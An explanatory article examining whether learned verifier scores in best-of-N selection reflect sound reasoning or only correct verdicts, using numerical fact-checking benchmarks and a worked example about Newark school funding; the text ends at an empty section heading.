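# How reliable learned verifier scores are as measures of reasoning quality

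## What a learned verifier does

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model trained to score reasoning that another model has written. Large language models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer it. The written argument is called the reasoning trace, the answer at its end is the verdict, and the model that produces both is the generator. A verifier takes the question and one trace and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. Developers use that number to pick the best of several attempts at a question, or to reward the generator during further training.

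A generator's response to the same question can vary from run to run, which is why there are several attempts to pick from. The generator builds its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called the temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Fifteen runs on one question may produce fifteen different arguments that reach two or three different conclusions, so some rule is needed to get one answer from them.

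### Best-of-N and self-consistency

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a verifier to choose among a model's solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, the verifier assigned each one a probability of being correct, and the system returned the solution with the highest probability. This improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The procedure is called best-of-N, where N is the number of solutions sampled.

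Self-consistency needs no verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled a set of reasoning traces for each problem and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning itself. They reasoned that many correct routes usually lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong ones. With PaLM-540B, a Google language model, voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method works only when answers come from a fixed set or can be matched with one another, because otherwise the votes can't be counted.

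Let yᵢ be the verdict of trace i and sᵢ its score. Self-consistency returns the most common yᵢ. Best-of-N returns the yᵢ with the largest sᵢ. A hybrid of the two adds up the scores behind each verdict and returns the verdict with the largest total. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that the hybrid did slightly better than best-of-N on GSM8K, lowering error by about one percentage point in one of their set-ups.

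Self-consistency and best-of-N can give different answers when most of the sampled traces make the same mistake. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from fact-checking. The claim was that the 1956 Republican Party platform supported equal pay, the minimum wage, asylum for refugees and union protections, and professional fact-checkers had rated it true. Nine of ten traces called the evidence conflicting, apparently because one passage quoted the 1928 platform, so self-consistency gave the wrong verdict. Best-of-N gave the right one because the verifier scored the only correct trace highest. The example was picked to show the method at its best. Best-of-N depends entirely on what the score responds to, so one bad trace with a high score can also override nine good ones.

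### Three designs of verifier

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole trace and learns from labels that depend only on the final answer. The design goes back to Cobbe and colleagues (2021), whose verifier took the full solution as input. It could therefore in principle pick up features of good reasoning, if those features helped it predict the label. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) is a little imprecise in describing such models as evaluating only the final answer.

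A process reward model scores individual steps in a solution. Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome reward models in 2022. Their annotators marked the first serious mistake in each solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking proofs, recounts that Lightman and colleagues scaled up human step-labelling for mathematics in 2023. Because human labels are expensive, many later systems estimate a step's quality from how often sampled continuations reach the right answer.

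These names don't reliably indicate what a verifier learned from. Chungkham and colleagues call their verifier process-based because it scores reasoning paths, but they labelled a training path as good whenever its verdict matched the fact-checkers' verdict. That makes it an outcome reward model by the definitions above.

Some verifiers write a critique of a solution before they score it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a language model to write a step-by-step critique and then respond to the question of whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "Yes" at that point. Since any one critique may contain mistakes, they sampled 32 critiques per solution and averaged the probabilities.

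An example from Zhang and colleagues shows what written critiques can add. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 and two other services at $10 each, with 20% off those two for bundling. His new bill is $10 + $16 = $26, a saving of $34. The solution being checked overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and reported a saving of $42. A conventional verifier, which outputs only a score, gave this solution 0.999. The critique-writing verifier found the error and gave it 0.0015. In a second example, which contained an algebra mistake, the scores were 0.827 and 0.438 respectively, so the critiques were far from unanimous. Zhang and colleagues chose both examples for display. More broadly, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4% when their verifier selected among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model. That figure counts correct answers and does not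 measure the quality of the critiques.

### Fact-checking numerical claims

Word problems contain every fact needed to solve them. Fact-checking is harder in this respect because the facts come from documents that may be incomplete, out of date or about something slightly different. The main benchmark for numerical claims is QuanTemp, a set of real claims about statistics, comparisons, intervals and dates that professional fact-checkers at outlets such as PolitiFact, Snopes and AFP had already examined. It has 9,935 claims for training, 3,084 for validation and 2,495 for testing, each labelled True, False or Conflicting. Conflicting covers evidence that is mixed, incomplete or inconsistent. False is by far the most common label, with 1,423 of the test claims.

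*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Prakash, 2026), describes a full fact-checking pipeline. A keyword search finds candidate passages for a claim. A model then re-ranks them by similarity of meaning, and the top three go to the generator as evidence. The generator, a small open model (Llama 3.2 3B), writes up to 15 traces at varying temperatures, each consisting of a justification and a verdict. The verifier, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, scores each trace. Its input is the claim, the verdict and the justification, without the evidence passages.

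One example is the claim that the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that "ObamaCare" would lead to the loss of more than 800,000 jobs. The verifier gave a score of 0.987 to a trace that answered Conflicting, 0.153 to one that answered False, and 0.043 to one that answered True. A vote among the three would have been a tie, but best-of-N returned Conflicting, which matched the fact-checkers' label. The justification in that trace is less impressive than its score, because it rests partly on other statements that supposedly make the evidence ambiguous, while the three excerpts that Prakash prints all repeat the figure of 800,000.

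The table compares the selection rules on QuanTemp by macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. The F1 score for a verdict combines precision (how often the system is right when it gives that verdict) and recall (the share of claims deserving that verdict that it finds). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, so the many False claims do not dominate the result.

| Study and generator | Single trace | Self-consistency | Best-of-N |
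|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash, Llama 3.2 3B, N = 15 | 39.9 | 41.0 | 51.5 |
| Chungkham and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, N = 10 | 44.8 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| Chungkham and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, N = 10 | 47.3 | 45.1 | 49.2 |

Best-of-N leads in every row, although by only two points over a single trace with GPT-4o-mini. The rows are not independent confirmations, since the two studies used verifiers with the same base model and fine-tuning settings. With Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier also fell short of the 72.9 that a perfect verifier would have reached by choosing a correct trace whenever one existed. The advantage nearly disappeared on ClaimDecomp, a set of 200 complex political claims, where best-of-N raised Prakash's accuracy over a single trace from 41.5% to 42.0%, a difference of one claim.

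### The Newark example

A simple example from QuanTemp is a claim by Ronald Rice, a New Jersey state senator, who said of Newark in January 2012 that "we're paying 80 percent of the school budget from local property taxes." According to the evidence Prakash prints, local property taxes supply $138.3 million, or 10.3%, of the district's budget, and state aid supplies $1.2 billion, or 86.3%, so the correct verdict is False.

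Three constructed traces, none of them the output of a model, show how differently a generator could handle this evidence.

| Trace | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Local property taxes supply 10.3% of the school budget. The claim puts their share at 80%. The two figures are far apart. | False |
| B | Local property taxes supply 86.3% of the school budget. The claim puts their share at 80%. The two figures are not the same. | False |
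| C | Local property taxes supply 86.3% of the school budget. The claim puts their share at 80%. That is close enough. | True |

Traces A and B both reach the correct verdict, but B mistakenly uses the state's share instead of the local one. C contains the same error and differs from B only in how much rounding it allows. B's stricter reading happens to give the right verdict on this claim.

The percentages in the evidence are for the 2023–24 school year, more than a decade after Rice spoke. The original fact-check, O'Neill (2012), *Ronald Rice claims Newark schools are funded largely by local property taxes*, used the 2011–12 budget, in which local taxes made up about 11% and state money nearly 80%. Both sets of figures lead to the same verdict, but trace A is well founded only in relation to the passages supplied. A careful human checker would have asked for the earlier year's figures.

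### Four meanings of "reasoning quality"

Whether trace B counts as good reasoning depends on which of four properties one has in mind.

A correct verdict is the easiest property to check, because it only requires comparing the last line of the trace with the fact-checkers' label. A and B have correct verdicts, but C does not.

A step is valid if it follows from what precedes it, whether or not the starting point is true. B meets this standard, because if local taxes did supply 86.3% of the budget, they did not supply 80%. C is debatable, because people can reasonably disagree about how much rounding a political claim allows. Uesato and colleagues measured validity separately from correct answers on GSM8K by having people inspect the steps of solutions whose final answer was right. One system, trained only on whether its answers were correct, got 23.5% of final answers wrong. Another, trained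 to imitate human-written solutions, got 22.3% wrong. Among correctly answered problems, the annotators found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first system's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. This shows that two systems can have similar answer accuracy but differ in the quality of their steps, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed and the plausible ranges overlap (7.9% to 31.7% against 4.8% to 18.0%).

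B fails because the evidence does not support it. The passages contain the figure 86.3%, but they attach it to state aid. This is a scoping error, in which a real number is tied to the wrong subject, period, unit, population, condition or source. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on verifiers for systems that retrieve documents, argues that reasoning in this setting should be checked for both logical validity and grounding in the retrieved passages. A trace that passes both checks is sound, and only A of the three is sound. A verifier that never receives the passages, like the one in Prakash's pipeline, cannot look up whose share the 86.3% is. It can mark B down only for something in the wording, or because it happened to learn something about school funding in Newark in training.

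The last property, faithfulness, is whether a trace reports the computation that actually led the generator to its verdict. Suppose the generator had been trained on the PolitiFact article, reached the verdict False for that reason, and then generated trace A to justify it. Trace A would be sound but unfaithful. Trace B could be a faithful record of a real confusion between two percentages. The text doesn't show how the generator reached its verdict, so a verifier whose only input is text must give trace A the same score whether the generator compared 80 with 10.3 or recalled the article.

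## What the score is trained to predict

A verifier can learn to check the steps and sources of a trace only if its training labels depend on whether these are correct. Chungkham and colleagues built VerifierFC, a verifier for numerical claims, using labels that depend only on the verdict, so its score is not trained to reflect whether the steps and sources are correct.

### How VerifierFC learns

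In *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Chungkham (2025) drew 3,500 claims from the QuanTemp training set and had Llama 3.1 8B write ten traces for each. Removing duplicates left 16,219 of the 35,000 traces. For training, Chungkham used 4,090 traces labelled 1, because their verdict matched the fact-checkers', and 8,885 labelled 0, and kept the rest for validation.

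The verifier is Llama 3.2 3B with an added output layer that returns a single number. Like Prakash's verifier, it receives the claim, the verdict and the justification but not the evidence passages, according to the formulas in both the thesis and the paper. The only evidence it receives is whatever the trace quotes.

Training minimises a quantity called binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Let y be the verdict of a trace, y* the fact-checkers' verdict, r the label (1 if y = y*, otherwise 0) and s the verifier's score as a number between 0 and 1. The loss for one trace is

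L = −[r log s + (1 − r) log(1 − s)].

A trace with the label 1 costs 0.11 if its score is 0.9, and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. (The paper prints its symbol for the fact-checkers' verdict where the label should stand. The thesis has the formula right.)

This is the standard way to train an outcome reward model. In *Math-Shepherd*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the same labelling for mathematics and acknowledge that it gives the wrong grade to a solution with bad reasoning and a correct answer. The standard method already uses incorrect traces as negative examples, although Chungkham and colleagues present their use of them as a departure from conventional reward models.

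The thesis mentions one exception. Chungkham kept some traces with plausible but hallucinated reasoning and labelled them 0, hoping to teach the verifier finer distinctions of quality. If any of those traces had correct verdicts, the verifier received a little training on the quality of reasoning itself. But the thesis doesn't say how many there were or how they were identified, and its definition of r doesn't allow a 0 for a trace with a correct verdict.

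### The ideal score

Suppose that many traces look alike to the verifier and that a fraction p of them have the correct verdict. If all of them get the score s, the average loss is −[p log s + (1 − p) log(1 − s)]. Its slope with respect to s is −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = p. With p = 0.7, for instance, the average loss is 0.61 at a score of 0.7, 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 0.76 at a score of 0.9. The score that minimises the loss is therefore

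s = P(y = y* | claim, trace, y),

the probability that the verdict is correct given everything in the input. Nothing in this expression refers to valid steps or properly sourced numbers.

Since y* is fixed for each claim, all traces with the same verdict get the same label. In the Newark example, traces A and B both answer False and get a 1, even though B attributes the state's 86.3% to local taxes. Trace C gets a 0. B and C open with the same false sentence, but training raises B's score and lowers C's, so it doesn't consistently penalize that sentence.

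The text of the trace is still a clue to whether the claim is true, because it may quote a telling passage or contain the sort of error that tends to go with wrong verdicts. How much an error lowers the ideal score depends on how much more common it is in traces with wrong verdicts than in traces with correct ones. Suppose 60% of traces have the correct verdict, and a misattributed number appears in 20% of those and in 30% of the traces with a wrong verdict. By Bayes' rule, the ideal score is then 0.50 for a trace with a misattributed number and 0.63 for one without. If the error were equally common in both groups, it would not change the score, even though it makes every trace that contains it unsound.

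Adding the evidence passages to the input would not solve the problem. They would show whose share the 86.3% is, but they would also let a verifier establish that Rice's claim is false. The loss would then favour a score near 1 for every trace that answers False, including B. The better a verifier can judge the claim directly, the less its ideal score depends on the trace.

Still, an outcome label can teach a verifier about reasoning indirectly. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-trained reward models approximated feedback on the steps because, they argue, a bad step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. If the invented figures are changed so that a mistake appears in 10% of solutions with a correct answer and 90% of those with a wrong one, the ideal score becomes 0.14 with the mistake and 0.93 without it, close to what a checker of reasoning would give. Uesato and colleagues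 expect the connection to be weaker outside mathematics. Fact-checking with three verdicts looks like a clear example, since a confused trace can easily reach the right verdict by luck, particularly when more than half of the test claims are False.

The derivation also describes an ideal that a model trained on 13,000 traces will not reach. A real verifier might score A above B because of an association it picked up in training, even though the labels don't directly train it to. Only a separate test could show whether it does this regularly.

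CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2*, the instructions for a 2026 competition in checking numerical claims, contains an example of verdict-driven scores. To illustrate the submission format, it prints 15 scored traces for a claim about a photograph supposedly taken from a hacked iCloud account. All 15 give nearly the same justification, that the evidence contains nothing about the photograph, but nine conclude False and six conclude Conflicting. The False traces score between 3.59 and 4.37, and the Conflicting traces between −6.02 and −5.30. If these scores are log-odds, as the negative values suggest, they correspond to probabilities of at least 0.97 for every False trace and below 0.01 for every Conflicting one. The fact-checkers' label was Conflicting. Almost all of the variation in these scores comes from the verdict rather than the wording. But one example chosen to show a file format proves little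 about verifiers in general, and the organisers, who include Chungkham and the other builders of VerifierFC, don't name the model that produced the scores.

### The Georgia Tech entry

One system from the same competition had a verifier that may have worked without using the reasoning at all. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes two verifiers from the Georgia Institute of Technology, both trained on the same kind of labels as VerifierFC.

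One verifier is a fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. To train it, Sinha and Shrestha sampled up to six traces per claim, about two with the correct verdict and the rest with other verdicts. They write that the model's input "concatenates the claim text and the trace verdict". Taken literally, this means the verifier never received the justification. Its ideal score would then be P(y = y* | claim, y), which is the same for all of a claim's traces that share a verdict. The model would therefore be classifying claims, and best-of-N would return the most likely verdict among those the generator proposed. The order of traces within a verdict would be arbitrary.

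Other details in the paper suggest the opposite. Sinha and Shrestha allowed inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, far more than a claim and a one-word verdict need. They set a limit of 512 tokens for their Arabic verifier because 95% of the training inputs fitted within it, and claims alone are unlikely to be that long. They also mention that each sub-claim in a variant of the system kept "the original verdict and justification". On balance, it seems more likely that the input included the justification and that the sentence describing the input is incomplete, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

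The other verifier is far simpler. It applies a linear classifier to TF-IDF features, which give more weight to words or fragments that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. Its input does include the trace and the evidence, along with counts of the numbers, years and months shared by the claim, evidence and trace. To choose a verdict, the system combines the five highest scores for each candidate and adds a small bonus for the number of contributing traces.

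The table gives the results on the English test set. Recall@5 measures how well a verifier ranks the traces, and the next section defines it.

| Verifier | Macro-F1 | Recall@5 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58.98 | 24.77 | 41.88 |
| Language model, claims split into sub-claims | 55.79 | 23.57 | 39.68 |
| Word frequencies | 58.78 | 22.21 | 40.50 |

The seven-billion-parameter model leads the word-frequency model by 0.2 points of macro-F1, which is probably too little to mean anything, and by about 2.6 points of Recall@5. The comparison isn't quite fair to the language model, because the word-frequency system chooses its verdict partly by voting. Changing the language model also made little difference. Llama 3.2 1B, which is a seventh of the size and has no special training in mathematics, averaged 41.42.

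If the language model had no access to the justifications, its 58.98 is what a claim classifier can achieve, and the reasoning contributed only a list of possible verdicts. If it did have access, the results still don't show that the justifications helped, because Sinha and Shrestha report no run without them. Training the same verifier on claims and verdicts alone would be an easy way to test this, and anyone who reports a verifier's accuracy on fact-checking could include it as a baseline.

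### Labels for single steps

A process label applies to one step, so it can in principle distinguish trace A from trace B by marking B's first sentence as wrong. Whether it does depends on who or what supplies the label.

Human annotators can judge a step directly. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues tested the value of such judgements by training several series of reward models on identical solutions and changing only the labels. For one series, a large process reward model labelled every step. For another, the same model gave each solution a single label, and for a third, the label came from checking the final answer. They then used each trained model to choose the best of 500 solutions to each competition problem. Step labels led to the most accurate choices at every size of training set, and final-answer checks led to the least accurate. Lightman and colleagues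 consider the main weakness of final-answer labels to be that they accept solutions with faulty reasoning and a correct answer, though they suspect that their set of problems exaggerates this weakness.

Shao and colleagues labelled steps without an annotator. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it eight times and counted how many completions reached the correct answer. Under soft estimation, the step's label is the fraction of completions that succeed. Under hard estimation, which they used to train their verifier, a step is labelled good if at least one completion succeeds. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. When selecting among 256 solutions by LLaMA2-70B, the verifier chose a correct answer more often than an outcome reward model did, with 93.2% against 91.8% on GSM8K and 44.5% against 40.4% on the harder MATH500.

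For these labels, Shao and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". This is a forecast of what follows the step, which can differ from whether the step itself is right. Let v be the chance that one completion from a step reaches the correct answer. If the eight completions are independent, the step gets a good hard label with probability 1 − (1 − v)⁸. A wrong step from which the completing model recovers one time in ten gets a good label 57% of the time. A valid step in a problem so hard that the model finishes it correctly one time in twenty gets a bad label 66% of the time.

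B's opening sentence, "Local property taxes supply 86.3% of the school budget", would probably do well under this scheme, because only one of eight continuations needs to reach the verdict False. A continuation could reach it by requiring an exact match with 80%, or by rechecking the passages and finding the right figure. With only three possible verdicts, such lucky recoveries should be far more common than in mathematics.

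The remaining source of labels is a judging model, a large language model that the developer gives the problem and the solution and prompts to assess each step. This is the right target, because the labels are for whether the step is correct rather than whether the solution goes on to succeed. However, the labels are only as good as the judge, and in fact-checking the judge would also need the evidence passages. Without them it could find nothing wrong with B's first sentence.

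### The Qwen comparison

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares labels from all three sources. The team trained process reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, and tested them in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, each verifier chose one of eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks, and the result is the share of chosen solutions with correct answers. In ProcessBench, the verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero.

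The last column of the table shows how often the verifier located the fault in ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer but a faulty step, as a percentage averaged over four problem sets. These solutions are the mathematical counterparts of trace B.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | Faults found behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
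| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 3.8 |
| Completions, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 22.2 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 26.2 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2 |

The verifier trained on human labels detected errors best and used the least data. It did best even on olympiad problems, although the annotators had labelled only an easier set. In the best-of-8 test, it scored below the verifiers trained on judge labels and on the Qwen team's completions. Zhang and colleagues say the two tests show opposite trends. That is true of these three verifiers, but the one trained on Math-Shepherd data came last in both tests. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are also small, and none of the four verifiers beat a majority vote, which got 66.2%.

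This is partly because best-of-8 gives a verifier no credit for rejecting a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct answers and found faulty reasoning in 5.1% of them on GSM8K and 43.4% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets. A verifier that correctly gives these solutions low scores can lose best-of-8 accuracy.

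Only the comparison between the Qwen team's completion labels and the judging model's labels uses the same training solutions for both. The other rows differ in the problems, the number of solutions and the models that wrote them, so the advantage of human labels may come partly from the data. In the controlled comparison, the verifier trained on completion labels scored higher on the easy problems of GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9) and much lower on Omni-MATH (19.8 against 36.1). On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, it accepted 41.3% of the solutions that contained no error, while the verifier trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. These results fit the calculation above, because a verifier trained on completion labels learns to give valid steps low scores when problems are so hard that those steps seldom lead to a correct completion.

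Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more of the eight completions to succeed for a good label, but both test results fell as the threshold rose. They got better results by keeping a solution only if the completions and the judging model agreed on where its error was. This left about 40% of the data, and the verifier trained on it roughly matched the judge-labelled one on ProcessBench. Their final seven-billion-parameter verifier, trained on a larger set filtered in the same way, reached an F1 of 73.5 and beat majority voting by 1.4 points. It still missed the fault in almost half of the solutions that had a correct answer and a faulty step.

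### Process models that score outcomes

A verifier that scores every step can still behave like an outcome reward model. Developers usually combine the step scores by multiplying them or taking the lowest, so the lowest score largely determines which solution ranks first. Zhang and colleagues found that four publicly available process reward models gave their lowest score to the last step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. For their own two models, the figure was about 18%. They conclude that tuning process models for best-of-N results has shifted them from judging the process to judging the outcome.

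The labels may explain some of this without any such shift. After the last step of a solution there is nothing left to complete, so a completion label there records only whether the answer is correct. The two models with the highest figures, both from the EurusPRM family, derive their step scores from a model trained on labels for whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues also found that verifiers trained on completion labels chose better answers when using only the last step's score, which is consistent with this explanation. For the verifier trained on the team's own 860,000 solutions, accuracy rose from 65.9% with the product of all step scores to 66.7% with the last step's score alone.

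This explanation is also incomplete. Some verifiers trained on completion labels give the last step their lowest score in only about 10% of solutions. One of them, in the top row of the table, found 3.8% of the faults in solutions with correct answers, so a verifier that rarely scores the last step lowest may still check the steps poorly.

Testing verifiers directly on steps is more informative. Zhang and colleagues compared two 72-billion-parameter verifiers, an outcome reward model and their own process reward model. The outcome model reached 68.9% in the best-of-8 test, and the process model reached 69.3%. On ProcessBench, where they submitted each step to the outcome model separately, it had an F1 score of 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the process model.

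## Why a correct verdict does not show sound reasoning, and what to measure instead

Flawed reasoning can reach a correct verdict, and the flaw can go unnoticed. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), ClaimTrace, a small model that writes a trace and then a verdict, checks the claim that water boils at 100C against a document that gives the boiling point as 212F. It correctly answers that the document supports the claim, but its trace first states that 100C "is equivalent to 100F" and only two sentences later that 100C equals 212F. The paper presents this trace as an example of a correctly handled unit conversion, and scoring only the verdict would also miss the error.

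### How CheckThat! 2026 measured reasoning

CheckThat! is an annual competition in automated fact-checking. Earlier editions of its task on numerical claims mostly tested verdicts. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) announced in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that the 2026 edition would assess both the verdict and "the quality of the underlying reasoning traces". For each training and validation claim, entrants received 20 traces generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They had to train a verifier that ranks the traces for new claims and returns a verdict based on the highest-ranked ones.

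The organisers chose three measures. Macro-F1 applies to the returned verdicts, with the F1 score for each verdict calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The other two measures apply to the ranking:

- Recall@5 is the number of relevant traces among the five highest-scoring ones, divided by the number of relevant traces for that claim.
- MRR@5 (mean reciprocal rank) depends on the position r of the highest-ranked relevant trace. A claim scores 1/r if r is at most five and 0 otherwise, and MRR@5 is the average over all claims.

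Final placings depend on the average of macro-F1 and Recall@5, so MRR@5 doesn't affect them.

All three measures depend on which traces count as relevant. Struß and colleagues define a relevant trace as one that leads to the correct verdict. This definition doesn't require valid steps or supported facts, so the measures reflect only whether the verdicts are correct.

Suppose a claim has 20 traces, 12 of which reach the correct verdict. Six of the 12 are sound, and the other six resemble trace B in the Newark example, which reached the right verdict by using the state's share of the school budget instead of the local one. Verifier X ranks the six sound traces first, then the six unsound ones, then the eight with wrong verdicts. Verifier Y gives the same ranking, except that it puts the six unsound traces ahead of the six sound ones.

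| Verifier | Top five traces | Recall@5 if a correct verdict makes a trace relevant | Recall@5 if the trace must also be sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | All sound | 5/12 | 5/6 |
| Y | All unsound | 5/12 | 0 |

Both verifiers return the correct verdict under best-of-N and have a reciprocal rank of 1, so they would get identical results in the competition. Yet one ranks the best arguments first, and the other ranks the worst of those that reach the correct verdict first. The same formulas would distinguish X from Y if the arguments were labelled for soundness.

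In this example, Recall@5 also has a maximum below 1. Only five of the 12 correct traces can be in the top five, so even a perfect verifier scores 5/12, or 0.42. The maximum falls to 0.28 with 18 correct traces and is 1 with five or fewer. Claims that the generator nearly always gets right therefore contribute least to the average. Dividing by five whenever there are more than five correct traces would solve this.

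Chance performance is also higher than one might expect. If a claim has 20 traces and at least one is correct, a random order gives an average Recall@5 of 5/20, or 25%, however many are correct. The best English result that Sinha and Shrestha report is 24.77%. This doesn't show that their verifier ranked traces no better than chance, because the chance level for their data could be higher or lower than 25%. The organisers removed near-duplicate traces, and with 15 traces chance rises to 33%. Some claims may also have had no correct trace, which would lower the average if the scoring counts them as zero, and the task description doesn't say whether it does. Without the result for a random order, 24.77% is very hard to interpret, even as a measure of ranking by verdict.

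The sample submission from CheckThat! Lab shows how closely Recall@5 depends on the verdict. The correct verdict was Conflicting, but all nine traces with the verdict False scored higher than the six with the verdict Conflicting. The top five therefore contained no relevant trace, and Recall@5 was 0. If the fact-checkers had rated the claim False, Recall@5 for the same ranking would have been 5/9.

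### How often bad arguments reach the right answer

How much this matters depends on how often unsound reasoning leads to a correct answer. Suppose a fraction a of traces is sound and all of these reach the correct answer. Suppose an unsound trace reaches it with probability g. By Bayes' rule, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning behind them is

P(unsound | correct) = (1 − a)g / [a + (1 − a)g].

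If half of the traces are sound and the unsound ones pick between two verdicts at random (g = 1/2), 33% of the traces with correct verdicts are unsound. This share falls to 25% with three verdicts, and to 1% if the answer is an open number that an unsound trace gets right one time in a hundred. In QuanTemp, 57% of the test claims are False, so a trace that answers False whatever the evidence is right 57% of the time. With g = 0.57, the share is 36%.

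*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measures the mismatch between correct verdicts and sound reasoning on a task with two possible verdicts. It studies generative reward models, which read two responses to a prompt, write a critique of them and say which is better. In one illustration, the prompt asks for the causes of the French Revolution. The model picks the better response but calls both factually correct and praises the winner's structure. A human critic preferred the same response because the other contained historical errors.

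The test data came from HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes people's preferences and their written reasons. When the models gave the correct preference label, their critiques were flawed in 44.24% of cases for the seven-billion-parameter reward model RM-R1, 33.62% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Wang and colleagues define these percentages as P(process = 0 | outcome = 1), the share of correct labels that have a flawed critique, and their introduction describes them the same way. Their first description, as the probability of an inconsistency between outcome and process, could also mean a share of all judgements. RM-R1 chose the right response in 65% of HelpSteer3 pairs, so correct labels with flawed critiques made up about 29% of all its judgements (0.44 × 0.65). The same calculation gives about 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The opposite mismatch, a good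 critique followed by a wrong label, was rare.

The figures also depend on how a model graded the critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main points from each human critique and each generated one, then measured how far they overlapped. This method matched Wang and colleagues' hand labels on 45 of 49 critiques (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 97%). Some of the critiques it counted as flawed may give a good reason that the human critic didn't think of. Gemini 2.5 Pro also has the lowest rate of the three models, and it graded its own critiques. It would be a mistake to rely on the exact percentages, but an error rate of around 8% is too small to explain a mismatch of 44%.

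The same study found an "extremely low" rate of mismatch for every model on mathematics problems from MATH-500, where Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. They add that developers of mathematical training data often remove multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer.

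That explanation fits harder mathematics less well. On Omni-MATH, the Qwen team's annotators found faulty reasoning behind more than 40% of correct answers. A low rate of sound solutions may explain this. By the formula, if a problem set is so hard that only 5% of solutions are sound, and unsound solutions reach the correct answer just 3% of the time, 36% of the correct answers still have unsound reasoning behind them. Requiring an open numerical answer is good protection against crediting unsound reasoning only when a reasonable share of solutions are sound.

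### When the verdict is enough

One could argue that verdict accuracy is the right measure for most users, who want to know whether a claim is true and never look at the reasoning. A verifier that improves accuracy is useful to them even if it prefers trace B to trace A. This is a good argument if the test claims resemble the ones people will submit, nobody reads or publishes the justifications, and the score isn't used to train the generator.

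The resemblance between claims matters because an unsound argument that gives the right verdict on one claim can give the wrong verdict on another. Suppose Rice had said that Newark paid 86% of its school budget from local property taxes. Trace B's misreading would then lead to the verdict True, since 86% is close to the state's 86.3%, although the correct figure for local taxes is still 10.3%. Verdict accuracy on a test set shows how often such mistakes produce wrong verdicts for that mixture of claims, but it is much less informative about a different mixture.

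Existing test sets may also demand little reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini write traces for examples from nine datasets of claims and documents, then classified the reasoning in each trace. Most of the reasoning consisted of finding a passage that matched or contradicted the claim. Step-by-step checking appeared in at most about 0.9% of the examples in any dataset. A high score on these datasets therefore mainly shows an ability to find the right passage. The analysis probably understates the need for reasoning somewhat, because it excluded the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the dataset's label, and those were probably harder on average.

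Verdict accuracy is not enough for a fact-checking organisation that publishes its justifications. Publishing trace B would put a false statement about Newark's budget beneath a correct verdict. Verdict accuracy is also not enough for a human editor who relies on the justification to catch wrong verdicts.

Checking the reasoning can also improve the verdicts themselves. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for critiques that resembled human ones, as well as for correct labels, its average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but the seven results it lists average 63.4%.)

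### Why the text cannot establish faithfulness

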